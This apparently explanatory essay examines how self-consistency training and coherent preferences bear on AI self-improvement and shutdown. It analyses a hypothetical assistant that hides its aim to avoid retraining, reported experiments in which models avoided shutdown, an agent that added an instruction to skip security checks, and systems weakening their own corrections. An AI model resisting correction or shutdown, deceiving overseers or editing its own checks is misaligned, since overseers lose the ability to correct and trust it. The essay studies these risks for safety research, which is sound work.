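An agent that maximizes expected utility may build a successor without a guarantee that the successor will keep its goal. Suppose the agent values staying as it is at 50, a more capable successor with the same goal at 100, and a successor with a different goal at 0. It will build the successor if it thinks the chance of keeping its goal is above 50%. If it expects that people will otherwise replace it with a system it values at 20, a chance above 20% is enough. A coherent system could therefore knowingly accept a large risk of losing its goal. Its makers might think that risk far too high, especially if the goal included the limits they had set.

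## Does training a model to agree with itself improve it?

Consistency training trains a model to agree with itself across rewordings, related questions or repeated samples, without outside labels. It uses coherence as a means of self-improvement, whereas people who ask whether a system can trust its successor usually treat coherence as a condition for safe self-improvement. If a model answers a question with a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, at least one answer must be inaccurate, so removing the disagreement seems to offer a way to improve the model.

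### Moving to the nearest coherent model

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove that training a model to agree with itself can improve it under certain conditions. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent inputs, such as a sentence and its passive form, or a photograph and a copy rotated 90 degrees. Their method, projection, replaces a model with the coherent model closest to it.

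If squared error measures the distance and both wordings are equally common, projection averages the two answers. Suppose the right answer to both wordings is 0.8. The original answers, 0.9 and 0.5, have a total squared error of

(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

Averaging changes both answers to 0.7, and the total becomes 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

The improvement of 0.08 equals the squared distance that the answers moved, 0.2² + 0.2². As in the accuracy argument for the probability axioms, moving to the nearest coherent pair of answers brings the model closer to every coherent pair, including the right one. In general, Mohri and colleagues prove that if the ideal model is itself coherent, then

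error after projection ≤ error before projection − distance moved.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so individual answers can get worse. If the right answer is 0.9, the total error still falls from 0.16 to 0.08, but the first answer, which was exactly right, is now wrong by 0.2.

The nearest coherent model also depends on how one measures distance. If the measure is relative entropy, which corresponds to scoring forecasts by their logarithms, projection averages the logarithms of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, so both answers become 0.75 instead of 0.7. Mohri and colleagues show that a single projection can guarantee improvement on many measures only under restrictive conditions.

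Projection can make a model less accurate if the two questions are not equivalent. Suppose the right probability is 0.9 that it will be dry at noon and 0.5 that it will stay dry all day, and a model gives exactly these answers. If someone treats the questions as equivalent, projection changes both answers to 0.7 and raises the total squared error from 0 to 0.08.

Small differences between the questions are less of a problem. If the right answer to the first question is higher than the right answer to the second by d, averaging 0.9 and 0.5 reduces the total error by

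0.08 − 0.4d.

Averaging therefore helps if d is below 0.2, half the gap between the model's own answers. A second theorem by Mohri and colleagues, for ideal models that are only nearly coherent, gives the same limit in this example. To apply this limit, someone still has to judge how similar the right answers are without knowing them.

The guarantee also requires moving to the nearest coherent model. A model that answered 0.5 to both wordings would be coherent too, but if the right answer is 0.8, its total error would be 0.18, higher than the original 0.10. Many practical methods reward agreement without finding the nearest coherent model, so the theorem does not rule out a similar increase in error.

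### The most predictable set of answers

In 2025, Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization. According to Qiu and colleagues, the method revises a model's answers step by step, towards a set in which the model can easily predict each answer from all the others. It matched the results of training on correct answers. But calculating these predictions takes a lot of computation, so the method works only for questions with a few possible answers, such as multiple choice.

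Qiu and colleagues propose a related measure that is easier to calculate. The model assigns a probability to the first answer, then to the second given the first, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole set, and its base-2 logarithm is the set's coherence. The negative of the coherence is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions, so the most coherent set also has the shortest description.

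In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. It gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. If the model answers each question separately, mustard beats mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup beats it on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers, because it takes −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

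A set of answers can have a short description and still be false. Qiu and colleagues suppose that someone knows the right answers to a few questions and wants to answer many more. Many sets of answers fit the known ones, so they add a penalty for long descriptions. They prove that, among such penalties, the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from measuring length with the closest available approximation to the source of the right answers. They treat a pretrained model as that approximation. On this account, the model still relies on an outside source, the text it learned from.

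In practice, their algorithm maximizes coherence alone. It repeatedly picks a question, shows the model its current answers to other questions, and has it answer the chosen question again. They conjecture that this is equivalent to the method in the theorem and support the conjecture with an informal argument.

The researchers tested the algorithm on school mathematics problems with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In the best setting, accuracy on 100 problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round usually came about halfway through, although picking the best of many noisy rounds exaggerates the peak. Meta reports 44.4% on the same benchmark using its own prompts, so the algorithm may mostly have recovered an ability that better prompts would also bring out. In early trials, some runs ended up producing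 only a narrow set of answers. To reduce this, the researchers generated half of the new answers using the original examples instead of the latest ones.

Another experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model gave the deceptive solutions a higher probability than the honest ones when it judged them one at a time. But seeing related solutions together raised the probability of the deceptive solutions less than that of the honest ones. This may be because a false solution has to avoid facts that a related solution relies on. The researchers asked GPT-5 to deceive, so the test may not detect a model that deceives for its own reasons.

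Qiu and colleagues predict two kinds of failure. The first occurs when the method is applied to many questions on a narrow subject that the model learned little about. Its predictions are then a poor guide, and accuracy can fall by any amount. The second occurs when the model's standard for a good answer differs slightly from what people want. The effect on accuracy is modest, but optimizing hard for a slightly wrong target can remove the desired quality altogether. After many rounds, Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw text that still scored well on automated tests but had become unnatural to read. They suggest stopping early, using fewer questions, or choosing answers more randomly.

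### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler method samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the model for giving it. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) lists a gain from 32.7% to 73.0% on a set of 500 competition problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Some of these gains probably come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 36.4% on problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, even though a majority vote can only reward answers that the model already gives.

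If the most common answer is wrong, the same reward makes the model worse. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers 20% of the time. The vote will usually choose the wrong answer. The model earns a reward for repeating it and nothing for the right answer, so it gives the wrong answer more often in the next round, and the next vote is even more one-sided. If each round doubles the odds of the winning answer, the shares change as follows:

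| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

After ten rounds, a batch of 64 answers would include the right one only about 5% of the time, so even a perfect judge could rarely pick it.

Training can also improve a model at first and then ruin it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a 2025 study by Shafayat and colleagues as an example. This can happen partly because unanimous answers earn the full reward whether or not they are right. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and win every vote. Early in training, the easiest way to increase agreement may be to solve more problems correctly, but later it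 may be to give answers that don't depend on the problem.

Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning as well. They found that in correct attempts, the final answer usually becomes more likely than the alternatives early in the reasoning and stays that way. Incorrect attempts take longer to settle on an answer. A reward based on this pattern brought Llama 3.2 3B to 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% for a method that used correct answers. The reward makes the "0" shortcut harder to exploit, but it still comes entirely from the model, and a confident misconception could also produce steady reasoning.

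Liao and colleagues use outside evidence instead. Another model turns each solution into a short program, and solutions whose answers match the program's output get extra votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8%. On the easier set of 500 problems, accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%. Checks like this work best where a computer can verify the answer.

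### How often is the majority wrong?

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a correct answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and sampled about 64 answers to each. Compared with taking a single answer, voting lowered that chance on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

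This happens because voting increases the lead of the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many of its answers is almost always wrong. If the percentages are swapped, the vote is almost always right.

Strong agreement was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On the questions where the models agreed with themselves most, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna studied voting at answer time and did not train the models on the results, but training on such votes would begin by rewarding many wrong answers.

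### Why wrong votes can still help

Wrong votes do less damage when a model trains on many different questions at once. A training step combines the rewards from a batch of questions into one change to the model's weights. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of ordinary size, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question's own reward, and the rest comes from the other questions.

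The effect of training on wrong majority answers depends on whether the errors push the weights in the same direction. Suppose the majority answer is wrong for 30% of a batch of 256 questions, or about 77 of them. If each error pushes the weights by one unit in an unrelated direction, their combined push is only about √77 ≈ 8.8 units. If they all push in the same direction, it is 77 units. Updates from correct answers tend to share a direction, so they add up, while unrelated errors mostly cancel.

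Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models. Apart from noise from the limited number of questions, majority votes and correct answers moved the weights in the same direction. For 76 questions with a wrong majority answer, they estimated that one training step on the whole batch would still make the right answer more likely in 82% of cases.

Another test started with correct rewards and reversed up to 30% of them at random. The direction of training stayed the same. But when the same share of reversals followed a rule, penalizing the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the errors no longer cancelled out and training lost that direction.

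The table showing the wrong answer growing therefore applies to a model that trains on one question, or on questions with related errors. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail on widespread misconceptions, and when a model trains on the same questions so often that its errors build up. Even in their experiments, training on correct answers gave better final results on new problems than majority rewards did. The two methods agreed on the direction of each step the researchers examined, but small differences can still accumulate over a long run.

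### Can exploration prevent collapse?

Developers can try to stop one answer from taking over by adding exploration, a term in the training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it has to be. In their simplest model, training on one question rewards agreement but also pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often. The outcome depends on the strength of that pull, c:

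- If c < 1/n, the answer that was most common at the start almost always takes over.
- If c > n/(4(n − 1)), the model ends up giving every answer equally often.
- Between these limits, the outcome depends on the starting point.

With ten possible answers, the limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. If one answer starts at 20% and the other nine are equally common, a pull above 0.18 is enough to stop it from taking over. Once it reaches 50%, the pull has to exceed 0.28. Preventing a collapse early therefore takes a weaker pull than reversing one later. Making sampling more random changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does, so it can't replace the pull.

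Exploration of this kind can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if it treats all answers alike, it never changes which of two answers is more common. It can only keep the right answer available for another method to find. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a bonus for rare answers, it was more likely to get a problem right at least once in 32 attempts than when they trained it without the bonus, but less likely to get it right in a single attempt.

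### Training against Dutch books

A model can agree with itself across samples or rewordings and still give probabilities that violate the axioms. Andrews proposes penalizing these violations directly during training. The model would give probabilities for linked events, and the penalty would be its incoherence score, the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities.

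Andrews proposes a similar penalty for preferences. The model divides a budget among goods at various prices, and its choices may imply that it prefers each of two bundles to the other. The penalty is the smallest fraction by which the budgets would have to shrink for these contradictions to disappear. A third penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain a model's investments. Andrews ran no training experiments, and he says the penalties should accompany other training signals because a perfectly coherent model can have terrible beliefs or goals.

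Dragonevskiy (2026) tested a version of the idea in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and gave a reason ordinary training leaves room for Dutch books. Suppose a model learns from two authors who disagree about a fact and write in different styles. To predict their text well, it should give the fact a probability of perhaps 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other. Someone who chooses the style of the question can then buy a ticket at 0.40 and sell the same ticket at 0.60. More text from the same authors doesn't remove the conflict, because predicting text never requires the model to compare its two answers.

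In the first training experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer factual questions from labelled examples. Training also penalized the model for any guaranteed profit a bettor found against it. Some bets exploited its answers to a statement and its negation. Others exploited its answers to the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The typical profit on negation bets fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only to answer factual questions. By the same measure, the party assistant's answers about rain would give a profit of 0.1.

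But two of the four runs collapsed. The models became coherent in useless ways, either by giving 0.5 to everything or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer tracked the truth. The penalty had rewarded any coherent set of probabilities, however far it was from the ones the models started with.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements known to be true or false. Over ten new runs, the average profit on negation bets was 0.0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without this penalty or the betting penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. However, both experiments used outside labels, so the model did not learn purely from agreeing with itself in either one.

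The betting penalty still had an effect beyond that of the accuracy penalty. With only the accuracy penalty, the profit on negation bets was 0.118, and the profit from switching formats was no lower than in ordinary training. Adding the betting penalty reduced the format-switching profit from 0.137 to 0.041. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family.

With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, one of four runs collapsed on factual questions. Four later runs with adjusted settings were all stable, though only two used each setting. Even before this training, the 7B model showed almost no incoherence on many questions because it was nearly certain of almost everything. A low Dutch-book score can therefore reflect overconfidence.

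Training a model to be more accurate can also make it more coherent. Andrews cites a study in which training a model to forecast real events made its forecasts more coherent, although the training did not reward coherence.

### When there is no right answer

The guarantee for projection compares a model with an ideal model. A mathematics problem or a question about the weather has an ideal answer even if nobody knows it yet, but for many questions about values, people disagree about what the ideal answer is or whether there is one.

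Sometimes there is a clear standard. Suppose the family's assistant should always refuse to reveal the guests' addresses, but it refuses 90% of the time under one wording and 50% under another. Averaging the two rates makes it refuse 70% of the time under both, and the total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18. But the assistant is now three times as likely to reveal the addresses under the first wording, which may be the one used for the most dangerous requests. Rewarding the majority answer would push it towards always refusing, but only because refusal was already the more common response.

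Suppose the assistant puts cost first under one wording and comfort first under another, and both are reasonable. Training can make it put the same one first every time, which would make it easier to plan around. But without a standard for weighing cost against comfort, the training has no error to reduce. The resulting ranking may depend on which wordings the developers included and how often each appeared. It may also be one that the model never gave in any single set of answers, as happened when researchers averaged models' judgments about moral violations.

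Qiu and colleagues are more hopeful about what coherence can achieve. They suggest that people recognized slavery as immoral partly because it conflicted with principles of innate human rights. A model that looked for such conflicts might likewise find moral mistakes that its makers had missed. But a defender of slavery could remove the same conflict by denying that everyone has those rights. In their method, whether the model rejects slavery or the principle depends on which set of beliefs is more predictable from what the model has learned. If most of its training text defended slavery, the model could keep its support for slavery and give up the principle.

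The finding about wrong votes suggests a similar limit. Mistakes about unrelated mathematics problems can cancel, but a prejudice that affects many judgments pushes them all in the same direction. More questions would then reinforce the prejudice, and no program can check whether the majority has the right values.

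## Could greater coherence make self-improvement more dangerous?

A coherent system with the wrong goal has a reason to keep that goal whenever it modifies itself. It would refuse a correction to that goal for the same reason Everitt and colleagues' realistic chess agent would refuse an edit that removed its goal of winning.

Suppose the family wants enjoyable parties, but the assistant has learned to maximize the number of photos that guests post. It expects 100 photos over the next year if it stays as it is, and 40 if the family retrains it. It could try to avoid retraining by hiding its aim, which would take effort worth 5 photos. If this works with probability p, it expects

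95p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 60p,

which is more than 40 whenever p is above 1/12. An 8.4% chance of success is enough to make resistance worthwhile.

An incoherent assistant may be easier to correct. If it puts photos first under one wording and the guests' comfort first under another, the family could describe retraining as a way to make guests comfortable, and the assistant might agree. But the family can't rely on this, because another wording might make it resist. If the assistant edits itself while it is putting photos first, its successor may lack the inconsistency that made correction possible.

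### What the argument assumes

The assistant in this example cares only about photos. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that some, such as respecting people's wishes, can count against preserving itself. Showing that survival would help with one goal does not show that it would help with all of them taken together. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals. To conclude that an agent would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to a catastrophe, we have to assume that it cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

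If the agent does care about people, coherent beliefs can make it more willing to stop. Thorstad notes that a request to shut down is evidence that something is going wrong. Suppose an agent values normal operation at 10, shutdown at 0 and a disaster at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1%, it expects 8.99 from continuing. If the request raises that chance to 5%, it expects

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5,

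and it prefers to shut down. The photo-maximizing assistant would learn from the same request only that it might soon lose some photos.

Some researchers have tried to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, whatever developers intend. Thorstad describes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in a situation it never met in training. The theorem starts with any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for another state that the agent could keep returning to, shutdown is no longer best for a patient enough agent. With nine such states, each set of rewards that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't.

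This makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce each of these sets of rewards. Thorstad considers that implausible because models apply what they learn to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of what it will do.

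The argument also holds only if the agent expects to be corrected, predicts how the correction would change its behaviour, and cares about what happens afterwards.

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but without clear evidence that a lasting goal was the cause. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and were told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply. The resistance in these models seems to have come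 from ambiguity about which instruction mattered more, rather than from defending a goal against correction.

### Accidents instead of plots

Hägele and colleagues doubt that capable systems will usually fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Very few of the possible systems that produce one step after another, as language models do, optimize a single fixed goal. Developers have to train a model to do so, and may not fully succeed. Random errors also tend to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The models in their experiments erred less consistently when they reasoned for longer, so the researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

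Accidents can still be disastrous. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, although nobody had planned it. If a group of AI agents takes a million actions a day, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such accident in a day is about 63%. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that real-world actions are often irreversible, so mistakes may be impossible to average out by trying again. A self-modifying system can also make an accident permanent, as when an agent added an instruction to skip security checks and later versions inherited it.

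Their own analysis leaves room for the more familiar danger too. They divide bias, the consistent part of a model's error, into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.1, and the variance is 0.04. The total error is

(0.3 + 0.1)² + 0.04 = 0.20.

If greater capability reduces the first gap and the variance to zero, the error falls to 0.1² = 0.01, all from the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that this part of the error would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly. The system would then make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would all result from pursuing the same wrong aim.

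An incoherent system may become coherent later, or build a coherent successor, just as a person with conflicting values can write a program that pursues one goal. The incoherent system's accidents would then be poor evidence of how the later system might fail.

### Leaving a gap on purpose

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thornley proposes making agents easier to shut down by giving them incomplete preferences.

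Complete preferences can give an agent a reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent with complete preferences earns money for its user, and is indifferent between earning $5 before a shutdown on Monday and earning $10 before a shutdown on Tuesday. If the Tuesday total rises to $11, the agent prefers the Tuesday shutdown and has a reason to prevent one on Monday. If the Tuesday total falls to $9, it prefers the Monday shutdown and has a reason to cause it. It is neutral only if the Tuesday total is exactly $10.

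Thornley's agent has preferences only between futures of the same length, so no change in the Tuesday total would make it prefer one day to the other. To train such an agent, developers lower its reward when it keeps choosing futures of the same length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it has to choose at random to vary the length. Thornley treats this random choice as a lack of preference.

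An agent that flipped a coin before deciding whether to allow a shutdown would be little use. But real actions rarely fix the time of shutdown, and usually only change its probability. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
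| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases. Thornley compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to make one of them more likely.

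The proposal therefore doesn't require good goals, but it does require that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at every possible shutdown time. Suppose resisting successfully would show the agent that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips by the later time instead of 2. Allowing shutdown would still be better if shutdown came early (1 paperclip against 0), but worse if it came late (3 against 10), so the basic rule would not settle the choice. Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble, partly because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so an agent that did resist would put very little effort into it.

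Thorstad objects that Thornley's design makes agents less useful. In a simple game, an agent can press a button to play for longer and collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but Thornley's agent leaves the length of the game to chance, however many coins are at stake. Some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable, because an agent that would give something up to keep working whenever that produced better results would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

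In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the training method on language models, then put the models in unfamiliar situations where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. They report that training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on at most 1%. This is encouraging, but an agent that fully met Thornley's conditions would never pay for such influence.

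### Would the gap survive self-modification?

An agent might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley answers that it can make a plan and stick to it instead. A separate problem is that an agent that doesn't mind being shut down might build a successor that does. Thornley notes that an exact copy would share the original's lack of preference. To produce a different kind of agent, the original would probably have to train it, which would be hard to do reliably and fairly easy for people to notice. This reply is weaker for self-improvement, because an exact copy is no improvement and training a successor may be the system's ordinary job. A commenter on Thornley's blog post *The Shutdown Problem* also argues that the agent would still prefer to build a successor, because it plans partly for the case in which nobody shuts it down and it is free to do whatever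 it likes.

Yudkowsky doubts that such exceptions to coherence can survive as an AI becomes more capable. He points to earlier attempts to make an AI indifferent to its shutdown button. Some were equivalent to making the AI certain that nobody would ever press the button, so it would tend to leave the button out of later designs as a useless part. Others made the AI act as if the chance of a press were fixed at, say, 10%. Such an AI could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to having the button pressed if the ticket lost. It would expect the button to stay unpressed 90% of the time, and would therefore expect a 90% chance of winning.

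His deeper concern is that developers have to train a system while it is too weak to hurt them and then rely on that training once it is much stronger. He expects that an AI trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 while it was weak would start to act as if the answer were 4 if developers made it far more intelligent.

The comparison with arithmetic is inexact because an agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will keep meeting evidence against this, but no fact about the world requires an agent to prefer a Tuesday shutdown to a Monday one. The comparison better fits another proposal, from a researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, to have an AI plan with a false model of itself that omits its stop button. A capable AI could discover the button, unless its designers kept it from using what it learned about itself. Still, Yudkowsky's point about training applies to preference gaps too, since an AI that chooses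 randomly in simple games may not do so when designing a successor.

According to Arbital, a deliberately incoherent design is possible but difficult, because training or the agent itself might remove the incoherence. A system that runs fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power and is forbidden to modify itself might stay incoherent, but it could not improve itself.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

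A system can also become harder to correct even if it doesn't resist correction. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a system that changes itself whenever it can prove the change raises its utility, as measured on its limited evidence. They ask when such a system can still learn from new examples.

The answer depends on the capacity of the rules the assistant can use, which is the largest number of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the assistant chooses between the garden and the hall by the number of guests. If it can use only a single cut-off, with one venue below it and the other above, it can learn roughly where the cut-off belongs from a few of the family's corrections. If its rule can switch venue up to nine times as the number of guests grows, it can match any ten corrections, even random ones.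 It could treat all ten as exceptions and still recommend either venue for an eleventh party size.

Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of learning, whatever the source of the examples, is possible if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules the system could ever reach, taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. If every change allows one more switch, each version has a finite capacity, but capacity grows without limit across the series. A system whose utility includes a bonus for capacity could approve every such change and lose the guarantee, and if it pursued that utility more coherently, it would approve the changes more reliably. Other utility functions don't necessarily lead to this outcome, but they don't prevent it either.

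To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose that a change must pass two tests:

- The measured error on separate validation examples must fall by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- The new rules must belong to a family chosen in advance, whose capacity is below a limit set by the amount of training data.

Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the measured error must fall by more than 0.05. If it falls from 0.200 to 0.149, the true error was at least 0.180 before and is at most 0.169 now, so the change is a real improvement. The capacity limit keeps ε small enough for this test to work. Because every accepted change lowers the true error by at least 0.01, a system whose true error starts at 0.20 and cannot go below 0.05 will make at most 15 changes.

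Learning may still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn much better than such worst-case limits suggest. The proof also assumes that examples are drawn independently from an unchanging source, whereas a family would mostly correct mistakes it happened to notice. If the system can rewrite the tests, it may have a reason to weaken them, so the tests need protection too.

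Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the idea to human correction. A system might learn that some kinds of feedback lower its reward, and edit itself to reduce the effect of that feedback. It would still accept updates and pass familiar tests, but the same correction would change it less each time.

The experiment offers only weak support. A small classifier trained up to a fixed budget, and a second version continued to 2.4 times that budget. Accuracy hardly changed (91.7% and 91.5%), but the benefit of an identical correction fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and neither classifier modified itself. The method may be more useful than the result. Before approving a successor, testers could give it and the original the same corrections and compare how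 much each improves on new cases.

### Which kinds of coherence help people supervise a system?

Coherence helps supervisors when it makes behaviour predictable, as with the caterer's discount, where one test covered every smaller offer. Coherent credences also help if the system reports them honestly. Suppose the family asks the assistant about a proposed edit to its prompt. The assistant says there is a 1% chance that the edited version will share the guests' addresses with anyone, but in another conversation it says there is a 5% chance that the edited version will share them with the caterer. Sharing them with the caterer counts as sharing them with someone, so the family knows before approving the edit that at least one answer is wrong. But a system that lied carefully could keep both answers consistent, so the family would also need to compare such forecasts with what happened after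 earlier edits.

Fixed goals about the far future are more likely to hinder supervision. The assistant that wanted photos resisted retraining because it cared about a whole year of parties. If it cared only about photos from Saturday's party, retraining on Sunday would not affect its goal and resisting would take effort, so it would let the family retrain it. It might still resist on Friday, and it would ignore any harm its plans caused after the party. But limiting its goal to the near future removes one reason to resist without making its preferences less coherent. Thornley's design also keeps preferences coherent among futures of the same length, where they are useful, and leaves gaps in preference only between futures of different lengths.
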